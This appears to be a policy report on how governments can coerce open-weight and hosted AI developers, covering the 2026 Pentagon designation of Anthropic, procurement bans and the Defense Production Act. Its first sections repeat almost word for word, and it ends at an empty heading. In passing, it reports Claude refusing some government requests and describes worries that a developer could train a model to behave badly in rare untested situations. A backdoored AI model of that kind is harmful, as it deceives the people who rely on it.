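# Open-weight AI models and government coercion: the state's powers over developers and what they mean for release policy

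## Open-weight models and what a government could demand of their developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Governments may pressure the developers of either kind because they want a model for their armed forces without the developer's limits, or because they fear what other people will do with it. This pressure is coercion when a legal order or a penalty backs it. Whether a developer can comply depends a good deal on whether the weights are already public.

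The question became urgent in 2026. In February the Pentagon declared the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms (Duffy, *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). The government also briefly forced two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable and Mythos, offline that year. Open-weight models were meanwhile months behind the best closed ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

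### Weights, hosting and open source

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text and having it predict each next fragment of a word. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that its predictions would have been slightly better. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed. Together with the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, they are enough to run the model.

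They also take up little space. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gathered likes faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey. Its roughly 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, can reduce that to about 14 gigabytes.

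American frontier labs have traditionally kept their model weights private. They run the models on their own machines and sell access through programming interfaces, as Vagle (2026) describes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Every request goes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log it, refuse it, close the customer's account or replace the model at short notice. A person who runs downloaded weights needs nothing further from the developer. Some companies do both: DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells access to copies on its own servers. It has as much control over those copies as any hosted provider, but that control doesn't extend to copies run elsewhere.

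Open weights are often loosely called open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, notes that weights alone come without the training code and data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model or fully examine how it was made. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the system, all the data the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of its data that the definition requires.

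The distinction matters for coercion because a typical open-weight developer releases the finished model but keeps the data, code and know-how for making the next one. A government can still demand these from the company.

### Who publishes open weights, and who uses them

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese labs publish both weights and code. Alibaba releases its Qwen models in many sizes, while Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM) have lately concentrated on large models. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also often mentioned. American publishers include Nvidia (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (GPT-OSS) and Meta, which became known for its open-weight Llama models and more recently released Muse Glimmer. Two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Reflection, joined them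 this autumn with models that drew wide attention. France's Mistral is the best-known European publisher.

The most careful count of the reach of open-weight models is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. The Chinese total had passed the American one in summer 2025. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives (models adapted from existing ones) started from a Chinese model.

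Later figures point the same way but are not all consistent. In August, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cited a Hugging Face report that gave Qwen over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, a rate that would give under a billion in six months. Use may have surged since then, but I would guess that the two sources count differently, because Lambert and Brand leave out several types of model that Alibaba also publishes.

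## Open-weight models and what a government could demand of their developers

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Governments may pressure the developers of either kind because they want their armed forces to use a model without the developer's limits, or because they fear what other people will do with it. Coercion is such pressure backed by a legal order or a penalty. A developer's ability to comply depends a good deal on whether the weights are already public.

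The question became urgent in 2026. In February the Pentagon declared the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, as Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. That year the government also briefly forced two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable and Mythos, offline. Open-weight models were meanwhile only months behind the best closed ones, and Washington, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), "debated a ban and declined it".

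### Weights, hosting and open source

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text and having it predict each next fragment of a word. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make its predictions slightly better. The numbers are fixed when training ends. These numbers and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, are enough to run the model.

Model weights also take up little storage space. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gathered likes faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey. Its roughly 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, can reduce that to about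 14 gigabytes.

American frontier labs have traditionally kept their model weights private. They run the models on their own machines and sell access through programming interfaces, as Vagle (2026) describes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Every request goes through the provider, which can log it, refuse it, close the customer's account or replace the model overnight. A person who runs downloaded weights needs nothing further from the developer. Some companies offer both options. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights and also sells access to copies on its own servers. It has the same control over those copies as any hosted provider, but not over the copies that other people download and run.

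People often use "open source" loosely to describe open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model or fully examine how it was made without its training code and data. Its definition for AI systems, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the system, and all the data the developer may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla checked sixteen well-known releases in August 2026, and none came with the account of its data that the definition requires.

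The distinction matters for coercion because a typical open-weight developer releases the finished model but keeps the data, code and know-how for making the next one. A government can still demand these from the company.

### Who publishes open weights, and who uses them

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese labs publish both weights and code. Alibaba releases its Qwen family in many sizes, while Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM) have lately concentrated on large models. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also often mentioned. American publishers include Nvidia (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (GPT-OSS), and Meta, which became known for its open-weight Llama models and more recently released Muse Glimmer. Two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Reflection, released models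 in autumn 2026 that drew wide attention. The best-known European publisher is France's Mistral.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. The Chinese total had passed the American one in summer 2025. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives (models adapted from existing ones) were based on Chinese models.

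Later figures also put Qwen ahead, though they are not all consistent. Zhang (2026), in the *Global Times* article *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cited an August report from Hugging Face that gave Qwen over 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The *Global Times* is run by the Chinese state. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, and at that pace six months would bring under a billion. Use may have surged, but a difference in counting is more likely, since Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and several other types of model. Individual American releases have far fewer downloads. 凤凰网 reported that by the end of November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million.

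Traffic is a better guide to use than downloads, which automated software tests inflate. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Mozilla found that of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026, eight had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

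Most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer survey. An order that bound every developer in the United States would thus not reach the original developers of the most widely used open models.

### From the training run to the user

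Until a developer publishes its model's weights, it fully controls the model. The weights are stored on machines it owns or rents, and it can retrain, shelve or delete the model. A supplier of computing power or funding could also end the project at this stage by withdrawing.

A developer publishes an open-weight model by uploading its files to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face, with a description and a licence. The developer can later delete the page, and the site can refuse the files or take them down. Removal stops new downloads from that page but does not affect copies already made.

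Those copies are hard to count, and nobody has a list of who holds which models. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model file as a download, whether a person or a program made it. Some programs fetch the file repeatedly, and deleting it would break them until their owners pointed them to another copy. But a large company can download the weights once, store them on its own machines and never contact the site again. Cloud services also keep their own copies, and other sites, such as ModelScope in China, distribute the same models.

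People who download a model can also change it. Some fine-tune it, meaning they train the finished model further, which can add abilities or remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm. Others compress a model or merge it with another, then upload the result under a new name. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring survey that independent developers' share of all downloads had grown from 17% to 39%, and that many of these developers were repackaging models in this way. By autumn the site held over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen. The original developer cannot control any of them. The hosting site could remove those it recognises, but it would depend largely on a tag that names the parent model, and an uploader can leave the tag out to avoid detection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing the origin of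 harmful models among those researchers still need to build.

Who can stop an open-weight model from being used depends on its size. Small models run on a laptop or a phone, where only the user, or someone with power over the user, can stop them. The largest Chinese releases of 2026 had up to 2.78 trillion weights and need data-centre hardware, which most people rent, so a cloud provider could cut off their access. A determined user can avoid cloud providers altogether by accepting a less capable model. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below.

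### Five demands

A government could ask a developer to supply a model, change it, withhold it, withdraw it, or stop dealing with someone. In the table, "before publication" covers both a model that nobody outside the company has seen and a hosted model whose weights are private.

| Demand | Can the developer comply before publication? | Can it comply after publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the model | Yes. It can hand over the weights or run the model for the state. | The state can download the model itself. The developer can still supply data, code, staff time or its next model. |
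| Change the model | Yes. A change to a hosted model reaches every user at once. | Only in new versions and on its own servers. Existing copies stay as they are. |
| Withhold the model | Yes. | No. The demand can apply only to later models. |
| Withdraw the model | Yes. The provider of a hosted model switches off access. | It can delete its own upload and close its own service. Other copies keep working. |
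| Stop dealing with someone | Yes. It can refuse contracts and close accounts. | It can refuse support and paid access. The excluded party can still obtain the weights. |

The first row can work in a state's favour, because a developer that publishes a model to avoid government coercion also gives the government that model. Well before the disputes of 2026, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that a defence ministry can run an open model on its own infrastructure and hire competing vendors to retune and maintain it. The developer's refusal to cooperate would then hardly matter for that model, even if the ministry wanted its limits loosened, because a ministry with the weights can do its own fine-tuning.

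Demands to restrict a model are different because they depend on the developer keeping control of it. The developer may not be able to keep that control by revoking the licence or forbidding use by a named party. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, and expects the courts to clarify this in time. Even if it does, many licences would rule out revocation. Meta, for example, released Muse-Glimmer-30B under the Apache licence, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. Licence terms are also unlikely to deter a user who means harm.

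Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's power to obey a later order and its power to correct a mistake. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes this as the lack of a "kill switch", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the phrase "no undo button". Suppose a developer learns that its model gives real help to people planning an attack. It can block those requests the same day if it hosts the model, but if the weights are public, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Many will, since Hugging Face found that engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, but the people planning the attack have every reason to keep the old version.

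A developer that cannot recall a released model is still exposed to government pressure. The government can fine it, cancel its contracts or threaten its next release. But no amount of pressure on the developer can bring the weights back, so a state that wants to restrict a model has good reason to act before they are released.

### Whom a state can reach

A developer in the country is the obvious target for a government order, which can affect its staff, offices and future products. The US government has no comparable power over Alibaba or DeepSeek, so it would have to work through other parties, such as the sites that host their models. The concentration of downloads would make this easier. In Hugging Face's spring survey, the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for almost half of all downloads. An order covering a few hundred pages on the site could therefore disrupt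 much ordinary use, at least until people found the files elsewhere.

Cloud providers are few and large, and they know who their customers are, but a customer can run a model on rented machines without telling the provider which one. Users range from government agencies, which a state can instruct, to hobbyists, whom it would have to find one by one. Businesses fall in between. Over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on Hugging Face, and a company with lawyers and auditors is likely to obey a ban that a hobbyist would ignore.

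Funders can also stop a model, and the state may be one of them. Hedlin notes that some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital because they give away their main product. He wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The Department of Energy already promotes such models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Conditional funding is not coercion in itself, since a lab can turn it down. But a lab is in a weaker position if it has come to depend on the money or if the government is its largest customer.

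## Procurement: contract terms, blacklisting and bans on federal use

A government can use its position as a customer to put pressure on an AI developer. It can refuse to buy a model whose terms it dislikes and, unlike most customers, it can also forbid its contractors to use the model on government work. In 2026 the Trump administration did both to Anthropic, and the resulting lawsuits are the best guide to how far these powers reach.

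### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see the military's prompts nor block a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not seem troubled by them. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

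That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services.

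Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary still handling the negotiations,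 emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The day after that email, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The case for and against the designation

The government argued that elected officials and commanders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about any planned operation.

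Michael added a security argument in a four-page memo, writing that AI models are acutely vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He could point to some incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has good reason not to want a supplier who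 might object partway through.

Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation, and he had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

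The government's lawyers then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude, and said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The new argument is harder to rebut, because a developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations that testers never try. But any AI developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

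### How a designation works

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with the military's computer systems through a global supply chain. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and extends similar powers to civilian agencies.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
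|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the agency can protect | National-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more generally |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
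| Outcome for Anthropic so far | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

No judge has to approve a designation in advance. Under the older law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees. The Pentagon's own rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case, Michael wrote it, although he was also negotiating the contract. The 2018 law normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion, but an agency head can postpone both in an urgent case. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

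A designation bars the supplier from covered contracts and subcontracts. In practice, contractors may not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported, but they can still use Claude in their other business. Hegseth's announcement went much further, saying that military suppliers could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this and asked the court to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote.

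Many companies had believed him. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company may well find this cheaper than keeping Claude out of only part of its business and proving it.

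### The rulings

Anthropic filed suit under both laws on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. On 8 April, a three-judge appeals panel in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

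On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a risk, because Congress had aimed that law at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The timing also counted against the government, since Michael dated his memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

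The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without a bad motive. The test, Katsas wrote, is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no kill switch, but this did not matter to the majority because the company shapes each new version through training, and the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority also thought it reasonable for Hegseth to break completely with Anthropic instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude individually.

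Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress had deceptive acts in mind. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national-security threat. Burke Kappler, a litigator for the trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that honest licence terms could now count as hostile acts.

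According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older and narrower law, but the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. majority concluded that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The second explanation is plausible for the designation, since the Pentagon had wanted that term for months. It is much less plausible for the order to every government agency, including those with no military role.

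On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it, noting that the full court had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold while the D.C. Circuit case proceeds. For now, Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, but the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

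### A developer without a federal contract

A developer that only publishes weights has no federal contract for the government to cancel, but a designation could probably still apply to it. Procurement rules under the 2018 law define a source as a supplier, or potential supplier, at any tier. If a defence contractor builds a product on downloaded weights, the government could argue that the developer of those weights is one of the contractor's suppliers, even if the two have never been in touch. Whether a free download makes the developer a supplier in this sense is an open question.

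The government would have a weaker case against an open-weight developer than it had against Anthropic. The developer cannot interfere with a copy on the Pentagon's own machines, and the Pentagon can hire someone else to update it. Hidden behaviour in the model could still be a concern, as could a licence that forbids military use, which the D.C. majority might treat much as it treated Anthropic's contract terms.

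If a designation did remain in force, contractors would have to remove the model from their defence work and identify which of their other models were derived from it. Open-weight companies earn nothing from downloads and usually make their money from hosting, support or custom versions. Many of the large businesses that buy these also have defence contracts, so a designated company could lose sales well beyond the military, as Anthropic did.

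Developers' dependence on cloud providers is a more serious weakness. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, and American developers rent much of their computing power from them. If Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had been lawful, these companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer that has never sold anything to the government could lose the computing power for its next training run in the same way. The government conceded that the ban had no legal basis, and for such developers this concession matters at least as much as anything the judges decided. It protects them only partly because, as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could enforce such a ban by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it.

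A non-profit laboratory has fewer customers to lose but may depend on public money. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation pledged $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, towards open models for science from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. A supply-chain-risk designation does not in itself cancel a grant, because a grant is not a purchase. But an agency could decline to renew the money or stop giving the laboratory time on publicly funded computers, and either could prevent a future model.

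Volunteer groups are the hardest to hurt through procurement because they have no sales to lose and often no grants. But they usually need someone to donate computing power. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, trained its 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX on machines from the cloud company CoreWeave. A donor with federal customers might withdraw as soon as its lawyers raised concerns. Groups that only fine-tune existing models need so little hardware that losing a donor would hardly slow them down.

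### Contract clauses and licence terms

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause applies to contracts through which the Pentagon buys AI services. A free download involves no such contract, so the clause binds a contractor that runs the model for the military but not the developer. The contractor can promise all lawful uses only if the developer's licence permits them. The Apache and MIT licences, which cover many open-weight models, place no limits on use. A licence that excludes military use would make the model hard for any contractor to offer.

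Civilian agencies have also been adding conditions to their AI contracts. An executive order of July 2025 directed them to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write this requirement into their contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, proposed a clause that would let agencies use the AI they buy for any lawful government purpose. These terms affect open-weight developers mainly through the companies that resell their models.

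Meta's Llama shows that a licence's ban on military use achieves little once the weights are public. Llama's early licences prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not recall the model. The ban had constrained the American military, whose contractors follow licence terms, more than the Chinese military. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among its partners.

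A developer would have trouble holding the US government to such a term. Even if copyright covers weights, under 28 U.S.C. 1498 a developer whose weights the government used without permission could claim money in the Court of Federal Claims but could not get an order to stop the use. The same rule protects contractors who act with the government's authorisation.

The Pentagon already uses open-weight models. In November 2024 the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned for military planning and intelligence work. Such models suit classified networks and remote units because they run without a connection to the developer. They also let the military avoid the kind of dispute it had with Anthropic. A developer that shared Anthropic's objections would give up the only leverage Anthropic had, the ability to refuse a contract, if it published its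 weights.

### Bans on Chinese models

The US government has restricted Chinese models more openly, mostly by name. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Navy told its personnel not to use it, and Texas banned it from state government devices. In February, members of Congress introduced a bill to keep it off federal devices. Another bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would have barred agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The annual defence act that became law that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

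Many of these measures responded to DeepSeek's hosted service sending users' data to servers in China. Running the weights on an American agency's own machines avoids this, but the developer may still have trained the model to favour certain views, or to write insecure code in some circumstances. An agency can test for this but cannot entirely rule it out. A ban on the weights therefore needs a different justification from a ban on the app, and lawmakers have not always distinguished the two.

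Congress can also restrict more of contractors' business than Hegseth could. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese firms as an important part of any system, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. A similar law for Chinese models would affect a large share of American industry. It would also have to define a Chinese model, because many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones. A definition that included adaptations would exclude many American developers along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, while one that omitted them would let a contractor keep using Qwen after lightly fine-tuning and renaming it.

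## Compelled supply: the Defense Production Act and other emergency powers

A government that wants a model from an unwilling developer needs a power to order supply, because blacklisting the developer reduces its business but does not get the government the model. The main such power in the United States is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. He blacklisted the company instead, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms.

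### The Act's powers

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Its strongest powers are in Title I. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president put any contract he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of a company's other work. He can also require anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it.

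An agency or one of its contractors marks an order with a rating, either DO or the more urgent DX, and the supplier must fill it before its unrated orders. The Commerce Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), forbid the supplier to charge more than it does for comparable unrated orders, or to refuse because it is busy with ordinary customers. Under the 2019 edition, the supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but may have as little as six hours if the government is responding to a disaster. Rozenshtein notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that agencies use these orders regularly, including for software. A rated order for a hosted model would give the Pentagon the same service sooner than other customers.

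Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate. The Code of Federal Regulations provides for three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders, an allotment limits how much of something a company may use for a given purpose, and a directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power except to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

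The Defense Production Act is much better suited to obtaining a model than to blocking its open release. A directive can order a company to stop making a product, but the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and that the military cannot otherwise get what it needs without causing hardship. A model file that anyone can copy for almost nothing is not scarce in any ordinary sense.

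Title VII lets the government demand information, with subpoenas if necessary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to make companies report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the scheme in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the Title VII power remains, and a new order could require the same reports from a developer that was about to publish its weights.

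Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The Act also protects those who obey. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later rules the order invalid. A customer could not, for example, successfully sue a developer for delaying its work to comply with an order. The wording may also cover harm done by a model after the developer removed its limits under an order, though this is less certain.

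The DPA has no authority outside the United States, according to a legal summary from AdvaMed (2020), a medical-technology trade group. The US government can ask for priority on foreign goods through arrangements with allies such as Britain and Australia, but it cannot send a rated order to Alibaba or DeepSeek in China.

### When the Act expires

Most of the DPA is temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September extended it again. The draft text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The government will lose its Title I powers on that date unless Congress acts again, but the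 protection from liability has no expiry date.

Congress is unlikely to abandon the Act for long, because presidents of both parties find it useful. Trump invoked it in June to address shortages in weapons production. In October he announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which lets the government pay companies to expand production. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises the Act as a general-purpose economic tool that relies on an ever-wider definition of national defence.

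A lapse might also matter less than it seems. The Act expired in October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and Congress did not renew it until the following August. In the meantime President George H. W. Bush told agencies to place priority orders under older laws, including the Selective Service Act, which is better known for the military draft.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the DPA to 2031 but narrow Title I. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency. This limit would have complicated Hegseth's threat, since he was trying to win a contract dispute, but it might not have prevented it. Dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time, many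 of them about foreign threats, and a president can declare another by proclamation.

### Existing products and new ones

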